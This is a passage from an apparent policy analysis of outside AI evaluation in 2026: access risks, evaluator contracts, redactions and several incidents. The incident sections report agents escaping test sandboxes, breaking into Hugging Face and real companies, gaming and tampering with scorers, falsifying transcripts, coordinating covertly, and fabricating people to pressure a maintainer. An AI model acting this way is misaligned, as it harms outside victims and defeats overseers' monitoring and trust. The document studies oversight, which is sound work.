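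More people are getting access to models with reduced or removed safeguards. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) describes agreements that the US government's CAISI signed in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The companies may give CAISI such models, and evaluators from across the government may take part.

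In the accidents disclosed in mid-2026, the models' own actions caused the harm, and no evaluator deliberately used a model against a victim. The best-documented case of people gaining access to a restricted model involved a contractor. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of companies, including Apple and Goldman Sachs. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), citing an earlier Bloomberg report, said that members of a private online forum gained access on the day Anthropic announced the release. They had used the model regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity, and proved it to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access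 to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*).

The vendor's role matters more here than the group's intentions. Every organisation with access to a restricted model, including an evaluator, adds accounts, staff and suppliers through which access can leak.

### Theft of weights and training secrets

Giving outside researchers access has led to one famous leak of model weights. In February 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone soon posted the weights on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta had given the researchers complete copies, which few people now propose for closed models. An evaluator who works through an interface to the company's servers has no copy to post, although Hurel and colleagues warn that a badly configured storage folder could still expose the weights.

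Knowledge of how a company trains its models can be valuable even without the weights. In 2025, US prosecutors brought new charges accusing a former Google employee of stealing secrets about the supercomputing centres where Google trains its AI. An embedded evaluator with employee-like access could see some of the same material. Hurel and colleagues also mention an Anthropic contractor that left a folder open to the public, with guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's AI. There was no evidence that anyone had misused it.

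The least documented risk is that evaluators who work for several companies could carry knowledge from one to another. This would be hard to prove. Apollo distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk from those that fit into a sentence, and an evaluator who remembers one of the latter, such as a training method, leaves no trace in a log. An evaluator's mistake can also affect several companies at once, as happened in 2026, when the security company Irregular tested several developers' models with the same flawed exercise. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports no evidence that any customer's data leaked.

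These judgements rest on what companies and victims have made public, and a developer that lost secrets through an evaluator might prefer not to announce it.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The most serious accident of 2026 happened in July, during OpenAI's own testing. OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. To measure the models' full ability, it had turned off its usual filters and reduced the models' refusals. The agents ran in an isolated environment where they could install software packages but not browse the internet (OpenAI, 2026). They found previously unknown flaws in the environment's software, escaped, and broke into Hugging Face's production systems to look for the benchmark's solutions.

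A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible for the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents took credentials and a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately left messages for one another, shared what they found and divided up the work. Some recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join in.

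Impossible tasks seem to have caused much of this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Most of the agents already had the hidden answer from cheating, but they kept looking for the intended solution because they had read the benchmark's public grading code, which also checks how a model found the answer. OpenAI's internal version didn't make that check, and the agents gained nothing from the attack on Hugging Face.

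OpenAI missed several chances to stop it. In late May, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents. The people who led OpenAI's response to a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant the messages were, and the tests resumed. OpenAI had software that monitored models' chains of thought, but didn't run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, an alarm at OpenAI went off on 19 July, and OpenAI publicly acknowledged its part on 21 July. METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour separately.

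No outside evaluator took part in the test, so stricter limits on outsiders would have made no difference. OpenAI also knew its own models better and had more control over its computers than most evaluators would. If it couldn't contain the agents, a small evaluator running a similar test might not be able to either.

### The Anthropic incidents at Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations in six of those runs. Anthropic had written instructions telling the model that it had no internet access, but the test environment, which Irregular had built, was connected to the internet.

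In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, after considering whether it was on the real internet and rejecting the possibility. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Mythos 5 then used. In the last case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it realised that the company was real.

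Anthropic thinks this pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish it.

Irregular and Anthropic shared responsibility. Irregular's environment had a connection it shouldn't have had, and its staff had missed the overlap between the fictional name and a real one. Anthropic had not checked the connection, limited where the model could look, or monitored the runs as they happened. The companies' accounts don't fully match. Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, while Anthropic describes three incidents, each in a different scenario.

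The earliest incident dated from April, so the problem went unnoticed for about three months. Two of the victims didn't know about the attacks until Anthropic told them, and it was still trying to reach the third. Only six of the 141,006 runs were bad, so checking a sample was unlikely to be enough. If a reviewer reads a random share *s* of the transcripts, the chance of seeing at least one of the six is 1 − (1 − *s*)^6. Reading 10% of them gives a 47% chance, and reading about 39% gives a 95% chance.

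Automated review is also difficult, because a cybersecurity test consists largely of suspicious behaviour. Irregular says existing monitoring tools flag most of the attacks a model is supposed to carry out. The real intrusions usually came late, often hundreds of steps into a run. Irregular typically has only 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which leaves little time to check the set-up.

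OpenAI's models had the same problem in Irregular's environment. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that one of them had exploited a real website and operated the site with credentials it found. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Meta also disclosed that a testing error had connected one of its models to the internet, and that the model had then exploited a weakness at another company.

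### The incident at UK AISI

UK AISI made a different mistake. It gave its agents internet access on purpose, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had the developers' cyber filters turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

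In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. Agents also left public messages and accounts for others to use, and GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left online.

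AISI had told the agents which networks to attack but not how they could use the open internet. In some runs, a badly written prompt also made the task look impossible to complete within its limits. This explains only part of the behaviour, since agents also broke the limits in runs where they had everything they needed. The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour.

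| Test | Who was responsible | Internet access | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | OpenAI | Blocked, but agents found a way out | Hugging Face, and OpenAI's security team |
| Irregular's exercises with Claude | Irregular and Anthropic | Open by mistake | Anthropic, in a later review |
| AISI's simulated networks | AISI | Open on purpose | AISI's security team, after about three days |

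Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped these different failures together. He said the failure they had in common was that nobody was monitoring the tests.

### New rules for outside tests

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them under new conditions. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices:

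- Run the test in an isolated environment with no internet access by default. The only outside connection should be to the model itself, and the evaluator should check this before every evaluation.
- Before starting, have the model look for weaknesses in the environment and try to escape from it, under close human supervision. Also confirm that the task has a solution.
- State which targets and actions are allowed, and phrase the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", which may be false.
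- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the test, and end the run if the model goes out of bounds.

Anthropic follows the same practices in its own tests. If an evaluator needs to give an unreleased model internet access, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits.

On 4 August, OpenAI announced a review of how it identifies risky outside tests, handles requests for internet access or lower safeguards, and sets expectations for isolation, monitoring and reporting. The concrete changes it announced later that month were for its own work. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is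 false.

The evaluators are also changing their practices. AISI will require a justification for internet access and is building monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Irregular plans to check the fictional names in its exercises against real ones before each run, because someone may register a matching web address after an exercise is built.

These rules make tests less informative. Real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate what a model could do for them. Explicit limits also change what a test measures. Telling a model not to contact real people shows evaluators whether it obeys, but not what it would do without that instruction, which AISI discovered in the case of Mythos 5. Simulations can recover some of this information, as when Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the AISI incident, but only if the model responds to a simulated internet as it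 would to the real one.

### The RUSI access-risk matrix

The RUSI paper offers a way to match protections to the access an evaluator requests. Hurel and colleagues developed it with 39 experts, including people from AI companies. Their Access–Risk Matrix has a row for each of eight kinds of access, such as querying a model, reading its internals or seeing its training data. Its columns list seven security risks and one possible outcome, the use of the model as a weapon.

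A "high" rating means the access is a main route for an attack that would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access makes the attack meaningfully easier, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. The ratings don't estimate how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do.

This is the row for querying a model, with protections that the paper suggests for each risk:

| Risk | Rating | What could happen | Possible protection |
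|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | Someone trains a copy on its answers | Watermarked outputs; limits on queries |
| Reconstruction of its capabilities | Low | Probing reveals what it can do and how it behaves | Review of query patterns |
| Manipulation of the model | Not applicable | Queries don't change the weights | None |
| Jailbreaks | High | The evaluator finds ways past the safeguards | Rules for disclosure; a fixed testing period |
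| Use as a weapon | Medium | Dangerous findings or jailbreaks spread | Vetting; a deadline for reporting dangerous capabilities |
| Accidental exposure | Low | The evaluator reveals a weakness by mistake | Staff training; secure handling of data |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Someone else uses the evaluator's account | Security keys; minimal permissions |
| Access that outlasts the test | Medium | The account still works after the agreed period | Automatic expiry |

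Suppose an evaluator asks to query an unreleased model for six weeks with its filters off. The paper's "high" rating for jailbreaks would matter less, because the evaluator wouldn't need to get past the filters. Misuse as a weapon would deserve a rating above "medium", since a stolen password would give a criminal an unfiltered model. The company might therefore put most of its effort into vetting, security keys and access that expires automatically. The paper calls its ratings indicative and allows for such adjustments.

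If the same evaluator wanted to query only the public product, nearly all of the risks in the row would already exist for every customer. The matrix doesn't compare the requested access with what the company already sells, which would be the useful comparison.

Changing a model's internals has the worst ratings overall, worse than those for reading them, and querying is among the safest. The paper also uses the labels AL1 to AL3 from the earlier table of access levels, but places raw chains of thought at AL2 instead of AL1. An evaluator who negotiates for "AL1" should check which version the company means.

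A larger gap in the matrix is that Hurel and colleagues concentrate on human attackers and human error, and mostly leave out misbehaviour by the model itself. In the row for tools and network access, only two of the eight columns have a rating, and both concern attackers who exploit those connections. The accidents that came to light two months after the paper's publication began with the model and reached the outside world, so a company that relied on the matrix alone would have had little warning of them.

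### What each protection costs the evaluator

Limited interfaces mainly protect against theft. A company can let an evaluator steer a model or read chosen activations without giving access to its weights, and it can cap the number of queries to make copying slow. But every new method may require the company's engineers to add a function, so the company in effect decides which experiments are possible. Caps also slow honest work. At 5,000 runs a day, the plan with 135,000 runs would take 27 days, almost all of the lowest access level's 20 business days (about 28 calendar days).

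On-site devices make it much harder to steal weights or training data in bulk, but an evaluator can still memorize short secrets. The evaluator must bring private tests and tools onto machines that the company controls, and may need permission to install them. Secure enclaves could reduce that problem but are still slow. An evaluator who wants to keep some questions secret could use the on-site machines for work on the model's internals and run the secret questions elsewhere.

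Vetting reduces the risk from spies and from people who might misuse an unfiltered model. It takes time, which is a serious drawback when the whole test lasts a week. It can also give the company a veto over individuals, as OpenAI has over Transluce's staff in their pilot. A company could reject a critic and call it a security decision. An independent body could do the checks instead and tell the company only whether a person had passed.

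Logs help a company detect copying, stolen accounts and agents that exceed their permitted limits. They also reveal private test questions to the company and let it prepare for the findings. The evaluator could keep the detailed logs and give the company only query counts and security alerts, allowing full access only when an incident is suspected. However, logs are useful only if someone understands them in time. For example, OpenAI had signs of trouble in May, before a breach in July.

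Isolated networks protect outsiders from the model and the company from theft, but they make tests less realistic and take time to prepare. Anthropic wants evaluators to test their environments at length before they begin, which would be difficult in the 48 to 72 hours that Irregular usually has. If companies require this without giving evaluators more time, the checks will displace some of the testing.

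Automatic account expiry is one of the easiest protections to set up, and it would limit the damage from forgotten or stolen passwords. But an evaluator whose account closed on launch day can't go back to the unfiltered model to repeat a result or check whether a later change has affected it.

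## The terms of access: scope, redaction, payment and publication

Besides vetting, logs and account expiry, the agreement between an evaluator and a company usually specifies which questions the evaluator may ask, which employees may answer them, and what the company can remove from the report. These terms can limit what the public learns even if nothing leaks and the evaluator does excellent work.

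### The contract excerpts of November 2025

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside evaluators. Under these terms, an evaluator may use its results in research and academic work if the use is noncommercial, discloses none of OpenAI's confidential information and has OpenAI's written approval before publication. OpenAI says it reviews these publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

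OpenAI defines confidential information broadly enough to include the outputs of any model that isn't yet public and anything the evaluator creates or discovers by using that model. The definition also covers unreleased "versions and snapshots", so results from an early checkpoint could stay confidential even after the finished model goes on sale. Because evaluators often get early checkpoints, OpenAI can control much of what they publish about their pre-release work.

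One of the excerpts makes the contract's terms confidential, so an evaluator bound by it would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers that OpenAI had to approve the report. Another, less restrictive excerpt ends most confidentiality duties after two years, though not for trade secrets, and exempts non-commercial research on publicly available models.

OpenAI has approved substantial reports under such terms, including METR's on GPT-5, Apollo's on o1 and Irregular's on GPT-5. Sato, who works at METR, later listed what was missing from METR's GPT-5 report: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. None of these omissions affected METR's conclusions. That is good evidence about one report, but a right of approval matters most for reports that are never published and for sentences that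 evaluators leave out because they expect a refusal.

### The agreements of October and November 2026

Anthropic could similarly have vetoed publication of Jurkovic and colleagues' review of one of its risk reports, although it blocked and redacted nothing. The arrangement with METR that Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 drops the veto. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Anthropic can still require redactions within categories of sensitive information it defined beforehand, and it decides which passages fall into them.

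OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations a month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One was Transluce, whose six-week pilot concentrates on OpenAI's own tests. The others were Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals. The agreements differ a great deal in subject and access:

| Agreement | Subject | What the evaluators can open |
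|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contracts, published in 2025 | A particular capability or risk, usually tested with the evaluator's own methods | Models intended for release; helpful-only versions and private information if the test needs them |
| Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | Risk assessments of Anthropic's models and practices | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors |
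| OpenAI and Apollo, November 2026 | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, records of changes to training, monitoring systems |
| OpenAI and METR, November 2026 | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of that run's checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records |
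| OpenAI and Goodfire, November 2026 | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own software |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't elicit it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the remaining claims.

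Agreeing on claims in advance makes a vague promise of safety testable, but it also confines the evaluators to dangers both sides have already thought of. METR has more freedom to set its own priorities and design its own searches and experiments, but only for the agreed training run. If a different run produced a worse model, METR wouldn't find it in this phase of the work. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

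Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, to help them make improvements, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is likely to be less useful than the other three as an independent judgement of OpenAI.

### Employee-like access and conversations with staff

Many researchers thought the pilots fell far short of the employee-like access Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

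Apollo's evaluators can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, the evaluators have to bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

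Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing four credible partners, but concludes that the pilots don't meet Altman's pledge. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies committed to work with independent outside evaluators. The pilots could plausibly satisfy that accord and still break Altman's pledge, which was much stronger.

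Apollo also agreed not to publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls attestation, or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was down for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it found there. If the records didn't show the gap, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the outage. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could tell readers about the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but not what the engineer had said.

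OpenAI has a reasonable case for this rule, since an employee can misremember and a formal statement makes the company answerable for its accuracy. The rule is hardest on evaluators when there is no written record of a problem.

Whether employees speak openly also depends on what they think will happen to them afterwards. On 9 October 2026, five weeks before the first public signs of the pilots, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. The Associated Press covered the dispute that month in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

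Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public accounts don't settle whether the employee broke a legitimate rule while talking to an evaluator or the company used such a rule to punish someone for being too frank. Either way, other employees now have a reason to be careful. With a list of approved contacts, they at least know which conversations are safe. But an employee who isn't on the list can't privately tell Apollo about a worry that managers don't share.

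### Time before recent releases

Apollo's four months are a big change from the testing that usually precedes a release. The list by miclchen gives these times for releases between August 2025 and April 2026:

| Model | Released | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
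| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | Eight days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least two to three days of attempts to break the safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | Three working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days, on two checkpoints |

Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluation methods and serious risks. Three business days is 15% of that. Even METR's three weeks with GPT-5 were only about 15 business days, although METR received its first checkpoint four weeks before the release. Many companies and evaluators don't publish their testing times, so these releases may not be typical.

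An evaluator given short notice can end up with nothing worth publishing. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop. Anthropic reported this in the model's system card. Otherwise, readers could easily have taken Apollo's early access as a sign that the model had passed.

More days would help, but part of the difficulty is that evaluators have to fit their work between the time a model is nearly finished and its launch date. Under the arrangements of late 2026, METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI can study training and internal use without waiting for a launch. They still need to test the finished model, because its safeguards may change in the last few days before launch.

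### Payment and other kinds of dependence

OpenAI offers all its outside evaluators compensation, as direct payment, free use of its models or both, and says that payment never depends on the results. Some evaluators decline compensation. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, and no donations made by or at the direction of employees of the leading ones. It is funded mostly by donations from foundations and individuals, and also receives money from UK AISI and from a contract with the European AI Office. But it uses a significant quantity of free tokens from the companies, which would otherwise be a large expense.

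Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is harder to achieve, because nobody can evaluate an unreleased model without its owner's cooperation. METR described the effect unusually frankly in its report on the pilot with four companies in early 2026. Its work relies on strong relationships with companies, METR wrote, and this affected both the design of the pilot and smaller judgements along the way:

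- It had a relatively high bar for deciding which redactions to contest.
- It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.
- It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak and marginal claim is ordinary editing. But an evaluator with nothing to lose might have contested more redactions, and the report gives little indication of which of the four companies was most careful. This supports Alfour's complaint that evaluators depend on the companies, even though METR takes no money from them.

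According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire might still be for sale one day, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Apollo and OpenAI have studied scheming together in several research projects. That experience helps Apollo find its way around OpenAI's systems more quickly, but it also means Apollo will partly be judging methods it helped to test.

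OpenAI's protocols for the pilots include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These rules can deal with shares and job offers, but they can't do much about an evaluator's need to be invited back. Companies choose their evaluators, so an organisation can lose future work without being given a reason.

### Control over publication

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the negotiations.

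According to these people, the companies worried that published findings could reveal trade secrets and that embedded evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals. One said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the concern about rivals is plausible. Using a separate team for each company would reduce the risk, but METR would need more staff, and no evaluator would see inside both companies, which would make them harder to compare.

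Another person, who knew about past dealings with the companies, told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a risk. For example, the amount of computing power used in a training run helps an evaluator estimate how fast a company's models will improve, but a competitor could also use it to work out what it would take to catch up. A clause that protects "intellectual property" therefore can't separate harmless redactions from damaging ones, so somebody has to decide case by case.

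Evaluators have worked under quite different publication terms since 2025:

| Work | What the company could do before publication | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| METR's report on GPT-5, August 2025 | Approve or refuse publication | Removed three kinds of detail |
| METR's pilot with four companies, early 2026 | Withdraw without any public notice; redact or anonymise its own non-public information | Removed some supporting detail |
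| METR and Redwood's Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Removed nothing important beyond what the report notes |
| Review by Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Veto publication or redact any part | Redacted nothing |
| METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
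| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Request redaction of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Reports still to come |

In the two cases where a company could veto publication, it removed little or nothing, while the heaviest redaction came under a clause with no veto. The subject of each report probably explains much of this, since a review based on a company's own risk report contains fewer secrets than a study of how fast its research is going. The wording of a clause is therefore a poor guide to how much a company will remove from a particular report.

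Letting companies withdraw silently can also bias what gets published. All four companies METR named stayed in its pilot to the end. If a fifth had joined and left after seeing METR's private report on it, the public wouldn't know, and the published results would cover only companies comfortable with their own.

Companies mostly settle disagreements over redactions internally. Anthropic decides whether a passage belongs to a protected category. At OpenAI, Transluce can appeal to a board committee, which is independent of the managers who made the decision but not of the company. Constantin reported that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before publication. The public loses less from a delay than from a redaction, provided that the delay has a fixed end.

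### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

The outside investigation of July's attack on Hugging Face had narrow terms. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the opening of the report, which names the investigators as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was working for METR under contract. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Goyal and colleagues add that the investigators had seven questions, all agreed beforehand, and couldn't query the model mainly responsible for the attack.

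OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. These advisers were helping OpenAI with its own investigation, whereas METR and Redwood published a separate report.

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. Three people working for six days have 18 working days between them, so reading every transcript on site would have meant about 72 per person per day. They would have had to rely heavily on automated searches, and at least one of their findings came from such a sweep. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises what they found:

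- About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.
- Within hours of the first message, agents had worked out a general method of cheating on the test. Much of their later effort went into making the cheating look legitimate.
- The most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it.
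- In more than 96 transcripts, agents had made it look as if they had run one command when they had really run another. The cases that the investigators saw were simple trials and easy to notice.
- GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, and the unreleased research model for most of the rest.

A reader can be fairly confident about what the agents did and wrote that week, because people whom OpenAI didn't pay read the raw records and their report includes plenty that embarrasses the company. The attempts to falsify transcripts raise doubt about those records, but Greenblatt says that although agents altered some logs, the investigators saw no successful change to the source of the transcripts they used.

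The agents' motives are less certain. The investigators inferred them from the chains of thought, which can mislead. After the incident at UK AISI, researchers were able to run Mythos 5 through simulations of the same situation, and they found that its stated excuses were unreliable. The Hugging Face investigators couldn't do this with OpenAI's research model, so they could report the reasons agents gave for attacking but couldn't change the task to see whether the attacks stopped.

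The investigation provides very little evidence about whether OpenAI has fixed the problem. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and the planned repairs. OpenAI also defined the period to be investigated. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, but both were out of scope. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out and had no remit to confirm its claims. Their work therefore doesn't confirm OpenAI's whole account.

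### METR's assessment of AI-accelerated research at Anthropic

Anthropic let METR study a much broader subject and gave it much more information, but cut far more from the resulting report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. This matters because models that help build their successors could make progress too fast for safety work to keep up. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

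METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential details that might help other AI developers move faster. This is a stronger reason than ordinary commercial secrecy, because if Anthropic has found ways to speed up AI research, publishing them could accelerate the race that worries METR. The redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and readers can't tell how much each motive contributed.

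METR describes Anthropic's right as covering any non-public information, which sounds broader than the predefined categories in the October arrangement. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so under the broader wording only Anthropic's own restraint would really limit how it uses that right.

Comparing Anthropic's public and private statements was one of the most useful things METR did. Brinsa (2026) describes the difference in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a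 factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

The public statement was literally true, and no outsider with only the public report could have objected to it. But a reader might reasonably have pictured a speed-up of 1.3 or 1.5. METR could correct that impression just by reading the private text, without running any tests.

METR also assessed the risk argument itself in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish this finding, even though it was uncomfortable for the company.

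A reader can conclude that a well-informed organisation with no funding from Anthropic saw a great deal of private evidence and was somewhat more worried than Anthropic's public report would suggest, but can't check the factor of two. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. The conclusion therefore depends on METR's judgement, and other experts can't see enough to say whether they would have judged differently. The redactions would matter less if the evidence had been clear, because most competent readers would have reached the same answer.

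Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, had warned about this in September. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. Financial auditors can give a short verdict on confidential accounts because people broadly agree on how to do accounting. The AI field has no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. This argument weakens the analogy with finance that Brundage and colleagues rely on, but it is also a reason to start building the methods they want.

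OpenAI restricted what the Hugging Face investigators could ask but removed little from their answers, while Anthropic let METR look widely and redacted much of what it saw. The public can end up with similar information either way, but METR's staff know what the redacted passages say and can object if Anthropic later publishes something that contradicts what they saw. The Hugging Face investigators cannot do this for material outside their scope, because they never saw it.

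### AEF-1 and reports that disclose their own limits

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, the coalition behind September's open letter, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations in general. The conditions cover independence, access and transparency. Independence concerns whether the company can influence the evaluator or its findings. Access concerns whether the evaluator gets what it needs to do the work, including time. For substantially novel systems, AEF-1 says that the various stages of an evaluation often need at least 20 business days. Transparency concerns what readers learn about the evaluation and the conditions under which it was done.

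An evaluator can also use the standard as a checklist for its report. Transluce plans to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot this way. The pilot lasts six weeks, well over 20 business days. Readers would want the entry on independence to mention that OpenAI can approve individual staff members. A shared checklist helps readers notice omissions, for example when an evaluator gives its testing time but not its source of funding.

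Apollo calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its own work "meta-transparency", and regards it as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. Evaluators have already tried several ways of using such a right:

- Greenblatt lists the questions that the Hugging Face agreement excluded, so readers don't mistake silence for approval.
- METR's November assessment has a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss.
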